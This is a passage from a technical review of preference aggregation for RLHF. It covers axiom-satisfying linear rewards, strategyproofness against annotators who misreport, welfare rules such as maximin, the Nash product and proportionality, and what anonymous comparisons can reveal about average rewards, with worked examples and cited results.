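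The condition on length also matters because the Pareto principle can fail when comparisons in some directions are longer than in others, even if the directions are evenly spread. A developer can fix this by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. The abstract for the conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* said that uniform coverage would recover "the axiomatic guarantees" in general, but the November 2026 version proves only the Pareto principle, and only under the condition on length.

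Spreading the directions evenly is much harder. Responses written by a language model probably differ mostly along a few directions, and no realistic number of comparisons can cover a space of 2,048 dimensions evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more in directions that have few, but they don't yet know how many comparisons would be enough.

### Correcting individual responses

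*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, takes the data as given and uses the corrections mentioned earlier, so that each response x has the reward v · x + ε(x). A linear program finds the vector and corrections that minimise Σ|ε(x)|, subject to

v · (x − y) + ε(x) − ε(y) ≥ η

whenever a majority prefers x to y. Here η is the smallest gap the developer will accept, and each weight in v must lie between −1 and 1.

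If the majorities form a cycle, the method first orders the responses by how many majority contests they lose and discards every verdict that goes against this order. It never discards a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats. The program therefore always has a solution, and the corrected rewards satisfy both the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency, whether or not people's preferences are linear.

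For the painkiller responses, the vector (−1, 1) produces the ranking B, C, A with gaps of at least 0.7, and no other allowed vector gives a larger minimum gap. The program needs corrections only when η is greater than 0.7. The ranking is still realizable in that case, so a positive correction doesn't prove that preferences are nonlinear.

Only the vector v is useful for new responses, but the v that needs the smallest corrections may contradict more preferences than another would. In one example, four responses are described by one feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With η = 1, the smallest total correction is 3.03, but it requires a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight reverses only two pairs but needs a total correction of 4.95.

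A second program therefore adds a penalty of λ times the total amount by which v alone falls short of the required gaps. For m responses and d features, the paper proves that the total correction is at most the smaller of

η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P| and (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋,

where |P| is the number of verdicts the program enforces, Δ is the largest distance between two compared responses, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. There are also cases that need at least half of η⌊m²/4⌋. The first bound comes from setting v to zero and spacing the corrections η apart, which is always possible. A small enough η makes the bound tiny, so a small total correction says little about how well a linear reward fits.

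The penalty on v is a majority-based loss, because it treats a unanimous verdict like any other majority. The impossibility result for majority-only rules therefore applies to v, the vector the developer uses. Although the corrected rewards satisfy the Pareto principle, v alone may violate it.

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction in violations compared with Bradley–Terry on the rankings of AI-written statements. This is the difference in percentage points between the two results we saw earlier for all 768 features. The advantage is much smaller with fewer features:

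| Features | All violations, Bradley–Terry | All violations, second program | Unanimous preferences violated, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences violated, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

In the first three rows, Bradley–Terry violates fewer unanimous preferences than the method does, although respecting them was one of the method's main aims. The method has a large advantage only with all 768 features, where we should expect a close fit anyway, so the advantage may not carry over to new questions.

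### Why a user may exaggerate

All these results assume that people answer honestly. Suppose a developer fits a Bradley–Terry vector to each person and adds up the vectors without rescaling them. If Ana is honest, she picks A over B 73% of the time and B wins. If she answers as though her vector were (1.5, 0), she picks A over B 82% of the time, and C, which she prefers to B, wins with a total of 1.63, against 1.6 for B and 0.7 for A. If she answers as though it were (3.5, 0), she picks A over B 97% of the time and A wins. She can change the result without misstating her ranking, by answering more consistently than she really would.

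Rescaling every vector to length one prevents this, but people can still misreport the direction of their vector, as the two Bens did earlier. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a method that maximises average welfare when everyone's preferences are linear. They show that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce welfare almost to zero even though a nearly perfect result was available.

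Ana can make A win by pretending to value a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose A uses bullet points and the other responses don't. If Ana claims to give bullet points a weight of 2, A's total rises from 0.2 to 2.2 and A beats B. Ben and Cal truthfully report a weight of 0, so their answers don't offset hers.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or only choose between two fixed outcomes. That person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or the two outcomes may be almost worthless to everybody. More data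 can't help, because the limit holds even if the developer knows each reported vector exactly.

To escape this result, the researchers assume that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. They then take the median of people's estimated weights for each feature. Since the estimates are uncertain, the method judges each policy by the least favourable median vector that is consistent with the data. With n comparisons per person and d features, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss in average welfare is roughly

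√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies.

This would require a lot of data, because the second term is small only if n is much larger than dk². In the heart transplant study, which had 26 people and six features, dk² is about 4,000, but each participant answered about 40 questions. A second condition for the loss to vanish is that the median and the average favour the same policies in a large population. In the Pell Grant example, the median student loses 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, but the average gain is 3.2 points.

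The assumption about features also removes some of the conflict. If the model could adjust detail and caution independently, it could write a response with plenty of both, and Ana and Ben would have no disagreement. But responses often can't be both brief and thorough, or both frank and reassuring, and people have the most reason to exaggerate in these cases.

Developers could also pay people to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Developers could instead adjust each person's influence over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls such a scheme truthful if honest workers get more long-term influence or payment than they would by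 misreporting. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, an earlier scheme by Hao and Duan does this by finding the most accurate annotator. That makes sense when there is a correct answer, but neither Ana nor Ben is more accurate about how much detail an answer should contain.

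## Should the aggregate serve the total, the worst off or each group in proportion?

Even if everyone answers honestly and the developer knows how to compare their scores, the developer still has to choose a goal for the aggregate. In the painkiller example, B has the highest total score, but C is best for whoever fares worst.

The goals diverge further when no compromise is available. Suppose Ana shares the assistant with two Bens, and the assistant can write only A or B. Always writing B maximises the total. Writing each response half the time does the most for the worst-off user, because all three users then get an average score of 0.5. Writing A a third of the time gives each group its proportional share.

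The main argument for the total is that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF. The main objection is that many small gains can outweigh one large loss. Each Ben gains 0.2 when the assistant writes B instead of C, so three Bens' total gain of 0.6 outweighs Ana's loss of 0.5. That seems acceptable for a matter of taste, but less so if Ana's loss were a serious harm.

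### Rules between the total and the minimum

The Nash product multiplies people's gains over a fallback, which is the outcome they would get without an agreement. Suppose the fallback has features (0, 0), so everyone scores it 0. The product for C is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.032. The product for B is 0 because Ana gains nothing. A is ruled out because it is worse for Cal than the fallback, so C wins. If we multiply Ana's vector by ten, C's product grows tenfold and B's is still 0, so C still wins. In general, the lengths of people's vectors don't affect which option wins.

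The choice of fallback affects which response wins. If the fallback is a curt and reckless answer with features (−1, −2), B's product is 3 and C's is about 2, so B wins. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that measures gains from each person's lowest score. This version favours C here but, like relative utilitarianism, it depends on the worst response on offer.

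Power means connect the total to the minimum. For positive scores x₁, …, x_N, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines them as

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses by the product of their scores, and as p falls towards −∞ it becomes the minimum. To use the formula on our example, we can add 1 to every score so that all of them are positive:

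| p | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 1.07 | 1.53 | 1.46 | B |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.74 | 1.47 | 1.43 | B |
| −1 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | B |
| −2 | 0.34 | 1.35 | 1.36 | C |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 | C |

The winner changes when p is about −1.5, and the developer can't determine from the three users' choices which p is right. B wins under the geometric mean here because adding 1 moved the zero point.

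In Sen's framework, using the total requires comparing people's gains, and using the minimum requires comparing their score levels. Adding 0.1 to all of Ana's scores, for example, leaves her preferences the same but affects the minimum, because B's lowest score rises to 0.1, above C's 0.08. The geometric mean needs a zero point for each person but no common scale, and other power means need both.

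Park and colleagues use a similar family that also allows negative scores:

(1/α) log((e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N).

The rule gives the average score when α is 0, and approaches the minimum as α falls and the maximum as α rises. For our three users, it picks B at α = −1 and C at α = −2. The researchers favour this family of rules because it satisfies six requirements from welfare economics. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that moving a benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not count as a loss. But any positive α violates this principle, since replacing scores of 1 and 0 with 0.5 and 0.5 then lowers the result. The researchers tested the family by combining three qualities of a summary (accuracy, coverage and coherence) instead of different people's preferences, and they present sample outputs without measuring how well each rule did.

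### Finding a vector afterwards

Except for the total, these rules don't directly produce a linear reward. But if the model can randomise, we can often find a preference vector that supports the chosen policy. Each policy gives every person an average score, and the achievable combinations of scores form a convex set. Suppose a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. A flat boundary then separates the achievable combinations from those that everyone would like better. The boundary's direction gives each person i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and the policy maximises the weighted total. Because scores are linear, it also maximises the score under the vector

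λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ.

To select C, we can give Ana a weight of 1.8, Ben 0.4 and Cal 1. The resulting vector is (1, 1), which scores C at 1.3 and the other two responses at 1.

The vector doesn't always determine the policy. If the assistant can randomise, it does the most for the worst-off user by writing C about 59% of the time and B 41%, which gives Ana and Cal an average of 0.29 each. The supporting vector, (2, 5), scores B and C equally, so a developer who kept only this vector would lose the proportions.

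Which vector protects the worst-off user also depends on the available responses. Suppose the assistant can now write F = (0.9, 0.6), which Cal scores at −0.36. C is still the best single response for the worst-off user, but (1, 1) now selects F. We would need a different vector, such as (4, 9), to select C. A vector that protects the worst-off user on one prompt can therefore fail to do so on another.

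We must also decide whether to apply the rule to each response or to long-run averages. For Ana and Ben, a coin toss between A and B gives each an average of 0.5, but always leaves one of them with 0. The response (0.45, 0.45) gives both of them 0.45 every time. The coin toss is therefore better for the worst off if we compare averages, but (0.45, 0.45) is better if we judge each response. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends using averages when people encounter a policy many times, and judging each outcome when a single run matters most. If we judge each response, there may be no vector with nonnegative weights that selects the one the rule prefers. For example, no such vector ranks (0.45, 0.45) above both A and B.

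In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe an algorithm that solves such nonlinear problems by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. They also propose preparing a small portfolio of policies that covers many possible rules. The developer still has to choose, but can see the trade-offs first.

### Training for the worst-off group

The philosopher John Rawls argued that we should judge a society's basic institutions by how they treat its worst-off members. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply a similar idea to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Let η be a group's share of the population, ε a measure of how much its choices differ from other groups', and D the greatest length of a feature vector. They prove that the vector fitted to pooled data differs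 from the group's own vector by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Small groups with unusual preferences get the worst fit. With two groups, the pooled chance of a choice is η times the first group's chance plus 1 − η times the second's, so it differs from the first group's chance by 1 − η times the gap between the two. The vector has to move at least some minimum distance to change a Bradley–Terry probability by that much.

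The result assumes linear rewards, bounded features and Bradley–Terry choices. It also assumes that the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, which is generally false when people differ, though the error can be tiny, as it was for Ana, Ben and Cal. The researchers then bound the group's loss compared with a model trained for it alone. This bound is also proportional to ε(1 − η), but the loss shrinks with the square of the disagreement when the disagreement is small, so the bound seems to be missing a square.

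"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. If two groups have different ideal models, any single model disappoints at least one of them, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces. That method works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to its users' choices, and repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
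4. Train the language model. At each update, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model to raise it, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

A weakness of step 4 is that the published algorithm compares the groups' rewards directly, without fixing a common zero point. Bradley–Terry fitting determines only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off.

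In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones, though this conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing users who had one of two preferences. The method sorted all the users into the correct groups after four rounds. The researchers also trained single reward models on different mixtures of the groups. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging by each group's preference:

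| Majority : minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The single reward does worse than chance for the minority once the split reaches 2:1. MaxMin-RLHF had win rates of 57.5% and 60.0%, but its training users seem to have been evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. On two other pairs of preferences, it beat a single reward trained on an even split by only 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points. If each of the 50 test prompts supplied one comparison, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

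Even splits also hide the practical problem that the method can't protect a group whose preferences it has learned badly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse as its share of the population fell, and that the minority needed a share of about 20% to reach some form of parity.

One remedy is to collect more data from the people whose preferences the model predicts least accurately. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses AI-generated labels for most comparisons and must decide whose real choices to collect. They prove that maximising average label accuracy can leave a group with very poor labels even when the budget could have covered its needs. Giving the group more weight can fix this. They also show that a rule like a power mean protects whoever has the worst labels, whatever weights the developer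 assigned, if its exponent p is negative enough. In their experiments with simulated users, training on AI labels alone gave worse predictions on average than training on correct labels alone, and collecting real labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of that gap.

### How much power does this give one person?

Protecting the worst off can impose large losses on everyone else. If a million Bens share the assistant with Ana and Cal, maximising the lowest score still means choosing C over B. Each Ben loses 0.2 to raise the lowest score from 0 to 0.08. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) calls the strict rule extreme and notes that developers can relax it.

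The rule also rewards exaggeration. Park and colleagues give an example in which people report how often they want the model to give each of two answers. One labeller wants the first answer 60% of the time, and everyone else wants it 20% of the time. The rule takes the lowest figure anyone reports for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. If the lone labeller instead claims to want the first answer 87% of the time, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, and the first answer gets about 60%, which is what that labeller wanted. The result is the same no matter how many people disagree.

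Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for the loss their answers impose on others, which makes honesty the best strategy in their model. They suggest that governments could impose the charge through taxes, or AI companies through pay. This seems difficult for ordinary annotation, because the developer would have to put a monetary value on people's dislike of a model's answers.

### Setting a floor instead

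A developer can limit harm without giving the worst-off person absolute priority. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Their model, as before, has a vector v and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If d is the difference between the responses' feature vectors, the model's impact is

ψ = average of (σ(v · d) − ½) d over all the pairs it faces.

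Person i's average gain over a coin toss is then vᵢ · ψ. Welfare is therefore linear in ψ, although it is a complicated function of v. Each pair contributes d multiplied by a number between −½ and ½, so the possible impacts, including their limits, fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Maximising welfare is therefore a linear program, and a floor on someone's welfare adds another linear constraint.

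Suppose the assistant chooses equally often between A and B, B and C, and A and C. To maximise the total, it should always follow the ranking B, C, A. On average, Ana then loses 0.33 compared with a coin toss, while Ben gains 0.33 and Cal gains 0.47. Now suppose nobody may do worse than with a coin toss. The best policy is then to choose C whenever it is available and toss a coin between A and B. Ana's average gain is 0, Ben's is 0.10 and Cal's is 0.06.

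Raising Ana's weight from 1 to 2.4 gives the same result. The sum of the users' vectors changes from (0.2, 1.6) to (1.6, 1.6), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works in general, with extra weight going only to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The extra weight depends on the pairs the model faces. If the model chose only between B and C, Ana's weight would be 1.44 and the vector (0.64, 1.6). Raising everyone's floor as far as possible gives the maximin policy as a special case.

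In our example, the floor reduces the total gain from 0.47 to 0.16. In the Community Alignment data, floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but higher floors lowered average welfare. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people. Some of them may have unusual needs, while others may only have badly estimated vectors, and the method protects both equally.

Floors still seem easier to defend than maximin for a chatbot with many users. A developer can, for example, allow each person to lose up to a tenth of the most they could gain, and see how much overall benefit would be lost under a stricter limit. But the calculation requires features that capture what people care about and a good estimate of which questions the model will be asked.

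### Giving each group its share

The case for proportionality resembles the case for proportional representation in parliaments. A group that makes up 30% of users shouldn't lose every dispute because it is outnumbered. A simple way to give it a fair share is to pick a person at random for each question and follow their preference, a rule called random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single vector can give every user the same average welfare as random dictatorship, or come as close as we like, though it may choose differently on individual pairs.

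Ordinary RLHF can serve each group in proportion to its size in a special case. Suppose people never make errors, everyone judges the same mix of questions, and the model chooses between responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. Each user's average welfare is then the same as under a random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen user picks the response. This proportionality is lost if developers train the model to pursue high rewards more strongly.

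Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to achieve proportionality using only anonymous comparisons. They want a rule with four properties:

- **Monotonicity.** Moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the model less likely to write it.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** The model writes each response with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first. A value of 1 for α means exact proportionality.
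- **Population-bounded manipulability.** There is a limit, based on a group's size, on how far the group can raise its favourite response's probability by lying.

For each response, their rule finds u, the lowest share of people who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison, and makes the response's probability proportional to u. The share of people who rank a response first can't be larger than u, because those people prefer it to every alternative. For A, B and C, u is 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the model writes A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. The first-choice shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so α is 0.75.

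C gets 25% even though nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons can't rule out that someone does. If the three rankings were A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A, every head-to-head result would be the same, but each response would be one person's favourite. Therefore, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can be exactly proportional in every case. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no such method can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. Their limit on manipulation is also loose, since a group with 10% of the population could, in the worst case, raise its favourite response's probability to 55%.

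Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, so the researchers offer an adjustable version of their rule that moves gradually towards the majority's choice.

They tested the original rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the rule's recommendation to a randomly chosen film 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for standard RLHF, but the rule's α was 0.49, compared with 0 for RLHF. The advantage in α was smaller when they trained a language model on simulated preferences. For preferences about style, α was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, and for preferences about expertise it was 0.14, compared with 0.13. The language model figures are less reliable because GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the model's responses.

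The most serious problem is that this kind of proportionality depends only on people's first choices. If the assistant wrote C 80% of the time and B 20%, Ana, Ben and Cal would all have higher average scores than under Kim and colleagues' rule or an exactly proportional lottery. Both methods give too little weight to a good compromise because it is nobody's first choice.

It is also hard to use a single vector to extend a proportional policy to new responses. If the original model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the vector (−1.85, −1.16) produces the 25%, 50% and 25% split. But it penalises both detail and caution, so it would lower a response's score for an improvement that all three users want.

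Maximising the Nash product takes compromises into account and still gives groups their share when no compromise exists. Suppose there are one Ana and two Bens, and the assistant can write only A or B. If it writes A with probability p, Ana's average score is p and each Ben's is 1 − p, so the product is p(1 − p)², which is largest when p is 1/3. If the assistant can also write the compromise C, the product favours policies that write C often. The developer still has to choose a fallback.

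## Can the aggregate be learned without knowing who made each choice?

To pursue any of these goals, a developer needs to know how much people gain or lose. Most preference datasets contain only anonymous choices, often one per person. No method can reliably identify the response with the highest average reward from such data unless we restrict what people's rewards can look like. If everyone's reward is linear and all the reward vectors have the same length, a developer can learn the average vector from one comparison per person, but not how unequally people fare.

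### Different populations can produce the same data

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, and each gains 1 point if the assistant writes A instead of B. The other 40% choose B. If each of them loses 1 point from A, then A is better on average by 0.2 points. If each loses 10 points, A is worse on average by 3.4 points. As long as nobody makes errors, 60% of choices favour A in both cases, however many people we ask.

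Errors provide some information about how much is at stake for people, because they choose more reliably when the stakes are higher. If 60% of people gain 1 point from A and the other 40% lose 1, A wins 54.6% of choices under Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the 40% lose 10 points instead, A wins 43.9%. But if the 40% lose 10 points and the 60% gain about 2.3, A again wins about 54.6% of choices, although B is better by 2.6 points on average.

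The problem arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out, as we saw with the Pell Grant, so a loss of 10 points and a loss of 20 give almost the same chance of choosing A. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would not arise if that chance rose in a straight line with the gain from A, because we could then calculate the average gain from A's share of choices.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no algorithm can learn to rank responses by average reward when a randomly drawn, anonymous user labels each comparison. Learning here means beating random guessing by some fixed margin, given enough data. The amount of data may depend on the average rewards, but not on how rewards vary between people. The proof assumes at least two responses, at least two types of user, and choice probabilities that change continuously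 with the difference in reward.

The paper's simplest proof multiplies everyone's rewards by 1,000 and adds indifferent people until only one person in 1,000 has any preference. The average rewards stay the same, but 99.9% of the labels are coin flips. With a large enough multiplier, a dataset of any fixed size looks like coin flips, yet the algorithm must still find the right ranking. The same argument works for every possible ranking, so the algorithm would have to favour all of them at once on the same random data, which is impossible.

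This proof needs rewards with no upper limit, which may seem like an unfair assumption. Another of their proofs avoids it by mixing user types so that every comparison splits exactly evenly, even though one response has the highest average reward.

Standard training still ranks responses by Borda count. Unlike the average reward, this ranking depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using rewards they estimated from the answers. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option.

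### What does it help to know about annotators?

Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. Let g be a person's reward for A minus their reward for B, and let ḡ be its average across people. Standard training treats the share of people choosing A as if it were σ(ḡ). Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

average of σ(g) ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) × (variance of g),

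where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. They prove that standard estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over separate data points, can't recover the variance from anonymous data. If J is the chance that a randomly drawn person would pick A twice, and p is the chance that they pick it once, then

variance of g ≈ (J − p²) / σ′(ḡ)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. This resembles the repeated questions that Saravanan and colleagues use to separate error from disagreement. Here, however, the developer can fit a model to pairs of different comparisons and use it to predict J, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

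The correction is reliable only when people's gains and losses are fairly similar. For example, when Ana, Ben and Cal choose between A and B, A's true share is 39.9%. The uncorrected formula gives 38.5% and the corrected one gives 41.5%, which is slightly further off. The correction did help in a synthetic test with three user types, where the average reward was highest near two extremes. Ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the extremes.

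Now suppose the developer knows every user type, all types are equally common, and one person of each type judges every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that training can then find the policy that is best for the average reward. It uses only comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's share of these unanimous results is

∏σ(gᵢ) / (∏σ(gᵢ) + ∏σ(−gᵢ)) = σ(g₁ + … + gₙ),

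where gᵢ is type i's gain from A and ∏ means the product over all types. The unanimous results therefore reveal the total gain. Ana, Ben and Cal all pick A 3.9% of the time and all pick B 15.8% of the time, so A wins 19.8% of unanimous results. This equals σ(−1.4), and A's total score is indeed 1.4 points below B's.

The method discards the other 80% of these comparisons. Ana and Ben disagree about A and B, so the three users are unanimous only when at least one of them errs. If nobody ever erred, the method would have no comparisons of A and B to learn from. With ten types who each choose at random, only 0.2% of comparisons would be unanimous.

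Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss of the kind they study must ignore any comparison on which types disagree. A loss is consistent if minimising it gives the right policy as the data grow. The theorem covers direct methods such as DPO, whose loss depends on the two responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to them. A developer who uses such a method must choose between a consistent result and efficient use of the data.

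The developer can avoid this choice by fitting a separate reward model to each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the comparisons with the average. That uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

The researchers also tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on labels from three simulated user types, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. However, they redrew the three users' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so the test doesn't measure what is lost by discarding disagreements.

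### One comparison each can reveal the average vector

Ge and colleagues get a more encouraging result in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* by making stronger assumptions. They assume that each person has a linear reward given by a vector of length one and answers without error. They also assume that, for any chosen direction, the developer can find two responses whose difference points in that direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to learn the average vector.

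The method asks each person about a random direction. Ana accepts a direction, meaning that she picks the response it favours, whenever it is within 90° of her vector. With two features, the directions she accepts form a half-circle centred on her vector, so their average points the same way as her vector. The same is true of everyone else, so with T people we can estimate the average vector as

v̄ ≈ (sum of all accepted directions) / (cT),

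where c depends only on the number of features and equals 1/π when there are two. If Ana, Ben and Cal each represent a third of a large population, the sum divided by T is about (0.02, 0.17). Multiplying by π gives their average vector, (0.07, 0.53).

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because people's choices on other pairs now show how much is at stake for them on A and B. Suppose A minus B has length 10. Someone who loses 10 points by getting A instead of B has a vector pointing directly opposite to A minus B, while someone who loses 1 point has a vector 96° from A minus B. Both choose B, but their vectors are 84° apart, so they disagree on 47% of comparisons in random directions.

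The method fixes every vector's length at one, so the estimate would be the same if Ana's stakes were ten times higher. Errors matter little if everyone is equally prone to them, because each person's accepted directions still average to a multiple of that person's vector. But people who make more errors get less weight, as they did in the Moral Machine average.

Covering every direction evenly is hard with 2,048 features because the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the square of the tolerated error. For an error of 0.1, that ratio is about 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

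### Two answers from one person reveal much more

Suppose one population is half Anas and half people with the opposite vector, (−1, 0), and another is half Bens and half people with the vector (0, −1). In both, every comparison splits evenly and the average vector is zero. But adding detail helps half of the first population and harms the other half, while it affects nobody in the second. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, so it can't support a goal that takes inequality into account.

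Rankings of three responses can distinguish them. We can use P = (1, 0.4), Q = (0.5, 1) and R = (0, 0) from the example of a Condorcet cycle:

| Population | Half rank them | Half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Split over detail | P, Q, R | R, Q, P |
| Split over caution | Q, P, R | R, P, Q |

Everyone ranks Q in the middle in the population split over detail, and P in the middle in the population split over caution, although every pair still splits evenly. Asking people only for their favourite of the three would also distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would choose Q and nobody in the second would choose P.

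Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis studied this problem in 2025 for linear rewards and Bradley–Terry errors. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary labels can mix different groups' preferences in ways that cannot be separated without additional structure, so developers should collect choices among three responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person also identify the mix of user types under mild conditions. In a related model, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that asking people for the best of three responses is essentially enough.

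Ge and colleagues prove similar results for people who don't make errors, using moments. The first moment is the average vector. The second contains the averages of squared weights and of products of two weights, which determine how much people's scores for a response vary. Higher moments average products of more weights, and all the moments together determine the mix of vectors. With n features and a tolerated error of ε, these numbers of people are sufficient, leaving out constants and logarithms:

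| To learn | Each person answers | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 1 comparison | n/ε² |
| Second moment | 2 comparisons | n/ε² |
| kth moment | k comparisons | (2π)ᵏ k n^⌈k/2⌉ / ε² |
| kth moment | 2 comparisons | k(n + 1)^(3k+2) / ε² |
| All moments | 1 graded comparison | No bound known |

Two comparisons per person are enough to estimate every moment because of a symmetry. One answer per person gives no direct information about quantities that stay the same when a person's vector is reversed, such as the square of the weight on detail. But that square is a product of two quantities that do change sign, and two answers from the same person let us estimate the average of that product.

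With the second moment, a developer can maximise the average score minus α times the standard deviation, where α sets how much inequality matters. In the painkiller example, B's scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.46 and 0.30 for C. C scores higher than B on this measure if α is above about 0.63.

Learning the whole mix from two comparisons per person is much less practical. Even with six features, as in the heart transplant study, the upper bound on the number of people needed for the third moment is about 6 billion divided by ε². Fewer may be enough, but this bound is too large to use for planning a survey.

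In a graded comparison, a person says whether they prefer one response to another by at least a set amount. One such comparison per person is enough to identify the whole mix for almost any choice of that amount, provided that a label like "much better" means the same amount to everyone. Some annotation interfaces already record the strength of preferences, but annotators may well use such labels differently.

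### How much welfare can anonymous choices cost?

A method that can't always find the best response may still find a good one. Distortion measures how far short it can fall:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average score) / (average score obtained).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of what was possible. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate distortion for people who score each response between 0 and 1 and choose A over B with probability σ(κ(u(A) − u(B))). Here u is the person's score and κ measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer.

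If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

D is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it equals 1 for a straight line. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against any rival policy, has a distortion of exactly D. Standard training has a distortion of at most D² if nothing limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. For large κ, the distortion of standard training is at least about κ, roughly twice the best possible.

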